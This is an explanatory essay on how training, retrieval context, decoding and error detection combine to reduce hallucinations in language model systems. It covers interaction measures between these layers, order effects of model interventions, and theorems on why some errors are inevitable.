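# How training, generation, context and detection combine to reduce errors in language model systems

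## Errors in language model systems and the four places to act on them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants, search tools and coding aids use these models to answer questions asked in ordinary language. The answers usually read well, but some are wrong. In medical diagnosis or legal analysis, even a small mistake can do serious harm. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such errors persist in models of every size.

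Engineers can reduce the number of wrong answers at four places in a system: in training the model, in the context it works from, in the procedure that generates an answer, and in the detection of errors in what comes out. Each of these places is a layer of the system. (The word has nothing to do with the layers of a neural network.)

### One question on its way through a system

Suppose a user asks an assistant to name the head of a city's port authority. Halvorsen held the job for years, and Pereira took over last spring.

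The first layer, training, ended long before the question arrived. Developers run the model over a vast amount of text and have it predict, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. Developers don't enter facts directly. If thousands of web pages name Halvorsen as director, the weights come to favour his name after a phrase like "the director of the port authority is", but if only one obscure page does, they may hardly change. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make answers that score well with human raters or automatic graders more likely. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, and it also affects how often the assistant replies "I don't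 know". The weights then stay fixed, so if Pereira was appointed after the training text was written, they contain no information about the appointment.

When a question comes in, the system assembles the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers: the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, results from tools such as a calculator, and often passages found by searching a collection of documents, a step called retrieval. A news item about Pereira can supply information missing from the model's weights without any retraining, but an old press release about Halvorsen can lead the model to a wrong answer.

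The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada and interest rates, where the token after "is expected to" is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with probability 0.3 and "hold" with probability 0.1. A rule then picks one token. A greedy rule always picks "raise", while random sampling picks "cut" about three times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three values become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature above 1 brings them closer together. The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

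No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. Even the greedy rule only picks the most likely token, and a bad early choice can spread because each token becomes input for the next. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes a biography in which the model picks the wrong occupation for a historical figure and then writes the rest of the life to fit it. Besides the rule for picking tokens, the generation procedure may include having the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or drawing several answers and returning the most common one.

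The last place to act is detection. A detector is anything that judges a finished or partly finished answer. It may be an uncertainty measure computed from the token probabilities, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), a second model that compares the answer with the retrieved passages, a program that runs tests on generated code, or a person. When the detector flags an answer, the system can try again, correct the suspect claim or withhold the answer.

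### What counts as an error

An error is an answer that is false, or that contradicts or goes beyond the material it claims to be based on. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement with either fault. The two faults can occur separately. In the port authority example, suppose retrieval has fetched the old press release. The answer "Halvorsen" is then faithful to the passage but false. If the model happens to produce "Pereira" from its weights, that answer is true, but the passage doesn't support it. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes this point with an outdated office-holder, and adds that the right answer changes if the user asks who held the post according to the document.

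Researchers define types of hallucination differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call a hallucination "intrinsic" when it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" when it adds something the source does not contain. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or reality. Because the same word covers a possibly true addition in one survey and a falsehood in the other, error rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

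An abstention, where the system declines to answer or says "I don't know", is not an error. It has a cost all the same. Take an assistant that answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Now let it decline 100 of them, of which it would have got 60 wrong. It gives 900 answers and 140 are wrong. Huang separates three quantities that a report of this result could quote:

- coverage, the share of questions answered: 90%
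- the error rate among answered questions: 140 out of 900, or 15.6%
- errors per question submitted, which is the product of the other two: 14%

The user has also lost 40 correct answers. An assistant that declined half its questions at random would, on average, cut its errors from 20% to 10% of all questions asked, but the answers it did give would be no more reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether a hedged wrong answer is a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word for confident mistakes, which give the reader no warning. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four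 said their own work had done so. They are right that confident mistakes are more dangerous. But an error count should still include "I'm not sure, but maybe Halvorsen", because it gives the user a false name, and exclude a plain "I don't know".

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In Pesaranghader and Li's illustration, answers that carry 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. In symbols, for n answers in groups B₁ to B_M:

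ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If an assistant answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and states 80% confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error is zero. But those confidence scores can't be used to find the 200 wrong answers. That requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which is a separate property from calibration.

### Where 200 wrong answers come from

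The assistant in the earlier example answers all 1,000 questions because the system tries again whenever its simple detector rejects a draft. The 200 wrong answers might break down as follows.

| Cause | Errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | 90 | The training text lacked the fact, or mentioned it too rarely to leave a usable trace |
| Fact known but lost in sampling | 50 | The model can produce the right answer, but this draw went elsewhere |
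| Bad passage supplied | 40 | Retrieval fetched something false or out of date, and the answer followed it |
| Wrong answer let through | 20 | The detector had the evidence to reject the answer and accepted it |

The numbers are invented for illustration, and real proportions will depend on the model and on what people ask. All 200 got past the detector, since all of them reached a user, but the last row counts only the 20 cases in which the detector already had the evidence, such as a good passage that plainly contradicted the answer.

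Kim and colleagues distinguish the first two causes by putting the same question to the model again in 30 paraphrases, with several variants of the instructions and five decoding settings, none of which adds information. If any attempt yields the right answer, they treat the fact as accessible to the model and call the error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible, and they call the error a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases give much the same labels as all 30. Because a single success is enough, the test can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge, and adding paraphrases can only change labels from confabulation to semantic illusion. Errors caused by bad passages are easier to diagnose, because an engineer can substitute a verified passage, as Huang describes, and see whether the answer changes.

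One layer can remove an error that arises in another. More training could teach the model some of the 90 missing facts, retrieval could supply many of the same facts, and a detector could make the system abstain on some of the rest. A lower temperature, a vote over several samples, or a detector that flags disagreement between samples might help with the 50 answers lost in sampling. Although several layers can address the same errors, researchers do not always try the simplest remedy first. In Kim and colleagues' audit, 15% of the papers concluded that the model needed external knowledge, but most of these (11% of all the papers) had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would have fixed the answer.

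### How surveys divide the methods

The remedies are harder to sort than the errors. Three of the surveys place the same four techniques under quite different headings:

| Technique | Alansari and Luqman | Lamba and colleagues | Pesaranghader and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieval | Data | External knowledge grounding |
| Changed decoding rules | Model-centric training and adaptation | Inference | Decoding control |
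| Voting over several samples | Reasoning | Inference | Prompt engineering |
| Fine-tuning | Model-centric training and adaptation | Training | Fine-tuning |

Other surveys classify the methods differently. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) separates decoding methods from prompting and from editing a model's stored knowledge. Li and colleagues divide errors into failures of knowledge, which they match with retrieval, and failures of logic, which they match with step-by-step reasoning. Huang groups methods by what they alter: the input evidence, the token scores, the internal states, the finished claims or the decision to answer. The core of Huang's review excludes methods that retrain the model.

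The four layers are divided by what a method changes: the weights, the material supplied, the way the system generates an answer, or the judgement of that answer. Some methods fit more than one layer. Step-by-step reasoning happens during generation, but developers now train models to do it, and the reasoning text, once written, becomes context for everything after it. It makes sense to class teaching a model to reason as training, and letting it reason for longer on a given question as part of the generation procedure. Retrieval is also hard to place, because developers can train a model to decide when to search or to judge what a search brings back. Huang remarks that this shifts part of the decision into training.

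Context-aware decoding also involves two of the four places, generation and context. The system computes the token probabilities twice, with and without the retrieved passage, and favours the tokens that the passage made more likely. This changes the generation procedure, but its only effect is to make the answer follow the context more closely. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method can make the answer more likely to repeat it.

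Lamba and colleagues classify repeated sampling as both detection, because disagreement among samples suggests an error, and prevention, because the majority answer is more often right. A system that votes over its samples and then measures their disagreement has two layers that rely on the same information, so a mistake that appears in every sample will get past both.

Most of these papers recommend using several layers at once. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single approach removes hallucination completely, and favour combining prompting or reasoning with retrieval and training. Lamba and colleagues, whose review covers 30 papers, call for coordinated measures at every stage. Cossio reaches a similar position, partly from a theorem that for any computable language model, there is some set of correct answers that the model will fail to match somewhere, however long it is trained. The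 theorem is a reason to expect some errors to remain, but it is a weak guide to practice because it does not show whether they will occur on questions people actually ask. Its definition also counts every output other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

The advice to combine layers is plausible, but the evidence for it mostly concerns one method at a time. In Lamba and colleagues' comparison, retrieval gains 10 points on Natural Questions, which contains factual queries, and voting over reasoning samples gains 17.9% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Adding these two figures would not show how the methods perform together on either set. Similarly, Huang declines to pool results across studies because their tasks, models, evidence and definitions of success differ. Li and colleagues observe that earlier surveys of hallucination tend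 to treat the methods as separate solutions and do not evaluate how they interact.

This leaves open how much a second layer adds to the first. Suppose that better retrieval alone would reduce the 200 errors to 100, and that voting over several samples alone would do the same. Together they would leave no errors if they fix different ones, but 100 if they fix the same ones, in which case the extra samples add nothing. The combination could even leave more than 100 if, on many questions, a misleading passage makes the wrong answer the most likely one but the model still sometimes gives the right one. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote over many samples is almost always wrong, while a single sample is right 40% of the time.

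## What it means for layers to complement, replace or undermine each other

An engineer can't tell how well two layers work together from how well each works alone. To find out, the engineer can run the same questions through the system four times: with neither layer, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. Each layer needs a clear "off" setting. With retrieval off, the model answers from its weights. With voting off, the system returns a single sample. With a training method off, the engineer runs a copy of the model trained without it.

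### Four error rates

We write the four error rates as e00, e10, e01 and e11, where the first digit is 1 if the first layer is on and the second digit is 1 if the second is on. For the assistant that gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, e00 is 20%. As before, we assume that either layer alone cuts this to 10%.

The error rate with both layers on is 0% if they catch different errors and 10% if they catch the same ones. If they work independently, the rate is 5%, because the second layer removes half of whatever errors reach it, whether or not the first is on. The first layer reduces 200 errors to 100, and the second reduces those to 50.

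The rate can also be 15%, higher than with either layer alone. The layers then conflict, and one undoes some of what the other achieved. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Some retrieval systems include a gate that checks for hallucinations or poor answers and refines the evidence when it finds a problem. On one question that needed several documents, the refinement discarded 14 of the 15 retrieved passages. In that experiment, answers stayed closest to the evidence with the gates switched off.

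If two layers act independently, their joint error rate should be e10 × e01 / e00, which is 5% here. The layers are complementary if they leave fewer errors than this, substitutive if they leave more but no more than the better layer alone, and conflicting if they leave more than the better layer alone. A conflicting pair may still be better than no layers, for example with an error rate of 15% instead of 20%, but switching one of them off would reduce errors further.

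### Percentage points or ratios

There are two common ways to turn the four rates into a single measure of interaction:

difference = e11 − e10 − e01 + e00

ratio = (e11 × e00) / (e10 × e01)

The difference is zero when the two layers together remove as many percentage points as the sum of what each removes alone. The ratio is 1 when the joint rate equals the rate predicted by assuming the layers act independently.

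| Case | e00 | e10 | e01 | e11 | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different errors | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | +5 | 1 |
| Same errors | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | +10 | 2 |
| Conflict | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15% | +15 | 3 |
| One layer enables the other | 20% | 18% | 18% | 8% | −8 | 0.49 |

When two layers work independently, they look like substitutes if measured in percentage points, because the second layer removes 10 points of error on its own but only 5 once the first is on. The ratio shows no interaction, because the second layer removes half the errors either way. The 5-point reduction is more useful for deciding whether to add the second layer, and the ratio for judging whether the layers interfere with each other.

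This section uses the ratio instead of the difference for two reasons. First, the difference depends on how hard the questions are. On a harder set, where the error rate is 40% with neither layer, 20% with either one alone and 10% with both, the same independent layers produce a difference of 10 points, twice as large as before, while the ratio is still 1. Second, adding percentage points can predict an impossible error rate. If each layer alone removed 12 of the 20 points, the predicted error rate for both together would be minus 4%. The ratio must be calculated from error rates, because using accuracies can also give impossible predictions. If each layer alone raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, multiplying the two improvements would predict a combined accuracy of 101%.

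Measuring the ratio takes many questions. If the true rates are those of the independent case and each of the four runs uses a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around the measured ratio is about 0.67 to 1.5. With 100 questions per run, it is about 0.3 to 3.5, which covers everything from strong complementarity to conflict.

Many papers use "complementary" more loosely. *InEx* (2025), which tries to reduce hallucinations in a model that answers questions about images, tests all eight on/off combinations of three components and calls their effects complementary because the full set scores best. One of its benchmarks, POPE, consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. If the POPE score is the share of correct answers, the error rate is 20.2% with no component, 13.6% with an introspection step and 14.8% with a visual check. If those two worked independently,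 the error rate with both would be 10.0%. It is actually 12.2%, a ratio of about 1.2. Adding a textual check to the introspection step does not lower the error rate. By this ratio, every pair of components is at least partly redundant, even though all three together work best.

### Two sources of complementarity

Layers can complement each other simply by catching different errors, even if neither makes the other work better. In the invented breakdown of the 200 errors, 90 came from facts the model never learned and 50 from unlucky sampling. Suppose that retrieval fixes all of the 90, voting fixes all of the 50, and neither fixes anything else. Retrieval alone leaves 110 errors and voting alone leaves 150. If their effects were independent, the pair would leave 82 or 83 errors, but it leaves only 60.

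The other source is one layer making the other work better, as in the last row of the table. Suppose retrieval fetches the news item about Pereira, but the model usually ignores it and answers "Halvorsen". A checker that compares answers with retrieved passages could catch this and make the model try again, but without retrieval it has almost nothing to compare answers with. Either layer alone lowers the error rate only from 20% to 18%. Together they lower it to 8%, compared with the 16.2% expected if their effects were independent.

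Even if the 2 points that each layer removes alone were separate errors, 16% would remain. The other 8 points of the combined reduction must be errors that neither layer can remove without the other. A clearly negative difference in percentage points is therefore evidence that one layer is enabling the other, as long as neither layer makes correct answers wrong.

When one layer enables another, an engineer who tries each alone may discard both. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) makes the same point about adding or removing one component at a time. Its experiment has four components that can each be on or off, and it tests eight carefully chosen combinations out of the 16 possible. Those eight are enough to separate each component's effect from the pairwise interactions, but not to fully separate the pairwise interactions from one another.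 The enabled layer also depends on the other, so when retrieval finds nothing relevant to a question, the checker is of little use either.

### What an average can hide

An overall ratio of 1 does not mean that two layers are independent on every kind of question. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions concern stable facts and 200 concern facts that changed recently. The wrong answers might fall like this:

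| Questions | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 on stable facts | 150 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 200 on recent changes | 50 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.2 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

Across all questions, the two layers look perfectly independent. On questions about recent changes they conflict, and a user who asks mostly such questions would be better off with one layer than with both.

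The average effect of a single method can also hide the damage it does in one category. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models relay what a document claims, and tests an instruction not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgment. For one model, Gemma-3 12B, the instruction lowered overall faithfulness by 6.6 percentage points. On one category of socially sensitive content, faithfulness fell by 26.3 points, from 86.9% to 60.6%. Without the instruction, the model had often restated the document's claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the paper counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out those disclaimers. The overall average also fell in this case, but a modest gain on the other categories would have hidden the damage.

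Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, found that the same feature can help on one type of question and hurt on another. He put 24 questions about long regulatory documents to a retrieval system with four optional features, testing all 16 on/off combinations with two models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The feature that splits each question into several searches raised the score by 0.12 on average. It raised the score by 0.63 on one type of question but lowered it by 0.22 on the type Chong had written to need it. Each of those types has only three questions, so these two figures could easily be noise. But a benchmark with only one type of question could have made the feature look either excellent or harmful, depending on the type.

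### Fewer answers and fewer errors

The four-cell test can also mislead when a layer works by withholding answers. Suppose two filters each block half of all answers at random, like the assistant that declined half its questions. The error rates per question asked are 20% with neither filter, 10% with either one and 5% with both, the same as for two useful, independent layers. But 20% of the answers that reach the user are still wrong, and using both filters cuts the number of correct answers from 800 to 200.

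Each of the four runs needs a count of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Two layers may complement each other in the errors they remove and still be a poor choice, because each blocks correct answers that the other would have let through. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), which trains models to verify their own factual answers, reports that adding changes to the context at answering time to an existing abstention method led to a greater loss of recall, meaning correct answers that the system could have given.

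### When the order matters

Some layers have a fixed order, since training comes before retrieval and a final check comes after the answer, but others can be applied in either order. Suppose a model produces five samples, three naming Halvorsen and two naming Pereira, and a detector rejects any answer that contradicts the news item. If the detector screens the samples before the vote, Pereira wins. If the system votes first, Halvorsen wins, the detector rejects him, and the user gets no answer.

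Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, introduced a way to measure such effects for changes to a trained model. They combined three kinds of intervention. Knowledge editing replaces particular facts the model has learned. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run the model by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantisation). Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They tested 417 combinations, with Llama-3 8B as the main model, and applied each pair in both orders.

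For any score between 0 and 1, such as how reliably the model gives the edited version of a fact, write s(AB) for the result of applying A and then B. The two measures are then:

order-free error = 1 − max(s(AB), s(BA))

order sensitivity = |s(AB) − s(BA)|

Order-free error is the shortfall that remains when the interventions are applied in the better order. The printed formula uses a minimum instead of a maximum, but the paper's explanation and results fit the maximum. When an intervention can be applied at different strengths, such as pruning different shares of the weights, the measures become areas above or between two curves.

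The results show why both order-free error and order sensitivity are necessary. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited facts by fine-tuning and also applied an unlearning method called gradient difference, the order-free error was 0.01, but the order sensitivity was 0.67. Nearly every edit worked in the better order, but only about a third did in the worse one. With a different unlearning method, representation misdirection, the same edits survived in either order. Compression often damaged edits, and the best order varied even between two quantisation methods. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ.

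Much of this did not show up in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Reversing the order of the editor MEMIT and the pruning method Wanda, for example, made no measurable difference to MMLU scores but changed the success of the edits by 0.24.

These measures serve a different purpose from the four-cell test. A high order-free error might mean that compression destroyed the edits, or that the edits never worked. Telling the two apart requires the score for editing alone, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues' framework also includes. Compression isn't meant to reduce errors, so most of their pairs test whether a compressed model keeps its corrections, and provide little evidence about whether the effects of two corrections add up. For layers that reduce errors, order sensitivity is best used as an extra check when the engineer can choose the order.

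Later papers measure order effects in other ways. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) tries every order of the special tokens it uses to control a model's output, and reports the average accuracy and the largest gap between any two orders. This extends the measurement beyond pairs, and the average is a more cautious summary than the best case because an engineer may not know the best order in advance. *Commutator Memory* (2026) compares models trained on the same two domains in opposite orders. A statistic computed from both models' weights correctly identified which order had produced which model in 66 of 72 tests.

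### What the usual tests leave out

Papers usually compare a new method with a system that lacks it. Two such papers, one for each layer, give at most e00, e10 and e01. Those three rates are identical in the first four rows of the table above, but the joint rate ranges from 0% to 15%, so the two papers cannot show which row applies.

Other common designs leave out different cells. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025), a survey with a taxonomy built on 221 studies, reports that most papers on reducing hallucination use several strategies at once, which makes it hard to credit the result to any one of them. Comparing the combination with an untreated baseline gives only e00 and e11. Removing one component at a time from a finished system gives e11, e10 and e01 but not e00. If the full system has an error rate of 5% and removing either layer raises it to 10%, the ratio is 1 for an untreated rate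 of 20%, 2 for 40% and 0.6 for 12%.

Large benchmarks don't necessarily show whether layers work well together. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) evaluates 72 configurations, but each is a single detector tried on one of four small models in one of three subject areas. The best of the six detectors overall, in which the model rates its own answer, reached an AUROC of 0.688. This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Cherif suggests that combining this detector with one based on agreement between samples could do better, but he doesn't test it. He also proposes a router that picks a detector for each question, at lower cost and with an estimated AUROC of 0.634, but each answer still gets only one check. The paper's title mentions mitigation, but its results concern detection, so it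 has no evidence on whether any two layers work well together.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) calls retrieval "potentially complementary" to methods based on consistency between samples, but leaves combining them to future work. The benchmark *PARALLAX* (2026) tested combined detectors. It found large gains only on datasets whose flawed construction made hallucinations artificially easy to spot, and no improvement on datasets that meaningfully tested detection. Its detectors all read the same model's internal activations, so the result may not apply to checks that use different information.

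The full test can be easy to run. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), which teaches models to counter cognitive biases, applies its revision step to both the original and the fine-tuned model. With the unrevised answers from both models, this covers all four combinations of fine-tuning and revision.

Chong's experiment shows what can be learned by testing two features together as well as separately. One feature uses tables of contents to find relevant pages, and another checks whether the answer covers every part of the question and searches again if it doesn't. The average score was 3.60 with neither feature, 3.90 with page-finding alone, 4.31 with the completeness check alone, and 4.29 with both. Tested by itself, page-finding would have appeared to add about 0.3. With the completeness check on, it added only about 0.06, averaged over the settings of the other two features in the experiment. Chong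 rightly treats this overlap as suggestive, because it is the only one of eleven interactions whose 95% interval excludes zero, and it shrinks when other models do the scoring.

Levy and colleagues compared predicted with actual gains on a larger scale, though within a single layer, context. Separate measurements of their three best retrieval techniques predicted a 47% gain in a standard measure of search quality, but a pipeline containing all three gained 17%. For faithfulness to the retrieved text, the predicted gain was 28% and the best full pipeline gained 32%. Neither comparison is a clean four-cell test, because the pipelines also differed from the baseline in other settings, and choosing the best of many pipelines tends to overstate the gain. Pairwise interactions explained less than 20% of the variation in faithfulness, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for their formal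 test.

Even a well-measured interaction may hold only under the conditions tested. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, a simple pipeline gave the best search results on collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents. From 25,000 documents up, a more elaborate pipeline did best, and at 200,000 it scored 13.7% higher.

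## What training can and cannot remove

Of the 200 errors in the invented breakdown, 90 came from facts the model never learned, the largest group. Training can't supply all of these facts, because many are so rare that even a huge collection of text mentions them once or not at all. Several theorems show that when facts are this rare, a model trained to imitate text will state falsehoods at a predictable rate. The theorems rest on different assumptions and differ most in how they treat a model that says "I don't know".

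### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, analyse a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and before any post-training. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict. Their argument has five premises:

1. The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and each states at most one such fact.
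2. Everything the documents state is true.
3. For every true statement of this kind there are a great many plausible false ones.
4. The training text gives no clue as to which of the statements missing from it are true.
5. The model is calibrated. For generated text, this means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group turns up as often in the model's output as in real text.

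Suppose a million training documents state one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once. Those facts were nearly left out of the sample, and their 20% share is a good estimate, called the Good-Turing estimate, of how often a new document would state a fact missing from the sample. To be calibrated, the model must also produce statements absent from the training data about 20% of the time. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

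In its simplest form, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents, and the inequality holds with at least 99% probability. In the example, with a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms are 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker bounds for cases where the text contains limited clues about unseen facts.

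The bound does not apply to facts that training text repeats. Most published articles are listed in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. It also does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. Models make both kinds of error, but Kalai and Vempala suggest that different architectures or learning methods might remove them.

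In this setting, the model writes documents without a prompt. It could avoid falsehoods by writing only documents that state no facts, but its output would then no longer match the mix in real text, and the miscalibration term would cancel the bound.

### From judging text to writing it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions, abstentions and other kinds of error. They compare writing valid text with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Half the items in their imagined test are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn evenly from all possible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a text as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

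err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left-hand side is the probability that the model writes an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the probability the training distribution gives to the same texts.

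A numerical example shows why this holds. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 30% of the errors and wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 30% of the model's output. If δ is zero, the model gives 10% of its probability to texts it rejects. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, which is very little, so nearly all of it goes to further errors. Errors therefore make up at least about 40% of the model's output. The test weights errors and valid texts equally, so the model misjudges 20% of the items, the average of 30% and 10%, and doubling that gives the same 40%.

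The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it applies to any model architecture. It holds for any δ but is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by one common factor and rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and training should make such a simple improvement. When the model answers questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

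Birthdays are their main example. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the bound becomes:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears only once. Suppose s is 20% and the model is calibrated. The paper's rule of thumb is that such a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples the formula gives 18%, but with one million it gives only about 8%, so the rule needs a very large training set. The paper also proves that a calibrated model need not do much worse than 20%.

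The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. If users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, s estimates how often a question will concern such a person. The model may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, and can therefore answer correctly about them.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. A model that gives the right date for everyone it has seen and answers "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions makes no errors. If the training examples always gave a date, its δ is 20%, which cancels the bound's 20% from facts seen once. Putting more abstentions into the pretraining text would not be enough, because a calibrated model abstains on a question as often as the text does, whether or not the model has the answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had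 no post-training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task, and better training can remove these. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. The bound based on facts seen once in training does not apply to this error, because the model was not missing a fact.

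### Whether some error is inevitable

The theorem that Cossio cites makes the broader claim that every model errs however its developers train it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They count as a language model any computer program that returns one fixed output for each input. All such programs can be numbered, and so can all possible questions. Suppose the correct answer to question 1 is some text that program 1 does not give, the correct answer to question 2 is some text that neither program 1 nor program 2 gives, and so on. Program 100 is then wrong on question 100 and every later question. Every program is on the list, so every program is wrong on infinitely many questions.

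Adding layers such as a detector doesn't avoid the theorem, because a model with a detector attached is also a program on the list. The theorem's weak point is its definition of truth, which allows any assignment of correct answers. The proof picks one solely to differ from what the programs output. The theorem also doesn't allow for abstention. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a program that always gave that reply would never err and the theorem would fail.

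Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the more natural question of whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that is always right, which Turing showed is impossible. So the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, but their theorem only allows the answers "yes" and "no", so it doesn't apply to a model that can abstain.

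A model can answer infinitely many questions wrongly and still rarely make an error, if those questions seldom come up. If question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, all the questions after the twentieth together account for about one in a million questions asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a single training procedure can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up. They assume that the training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as users' questions, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there is enough data. Calculating in advance how much data is enough also requires some knowledge of how quickly questions become rarer as they get longer.

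The procedure in their proof is rote memorisation. It stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters, and the amount of data the proof requires grows at the same exponential rate. Suzuki and colleagues show that no procedure can avoid this growth unless it exploits some regularity in language. They are right that the list argument does not explain the errors users see, but their result is not evidence that developers could collect enough data to remove those errors. The result does not depend on abstention, because it holds even if every empty reply counts as an error. If an empty reply counted as "I don't know", the memoriser would make no errors however little data it had, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

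Kalai and Vempala's lower bound holds even when the training data and the real world follow the same distribution, although Suzuki and colleagues say it concerns training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible, because as data accumulate from an unchanging world, fewer questions concern unseen facts and the lower bound falls. How far it falls in practice is less clear. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows.

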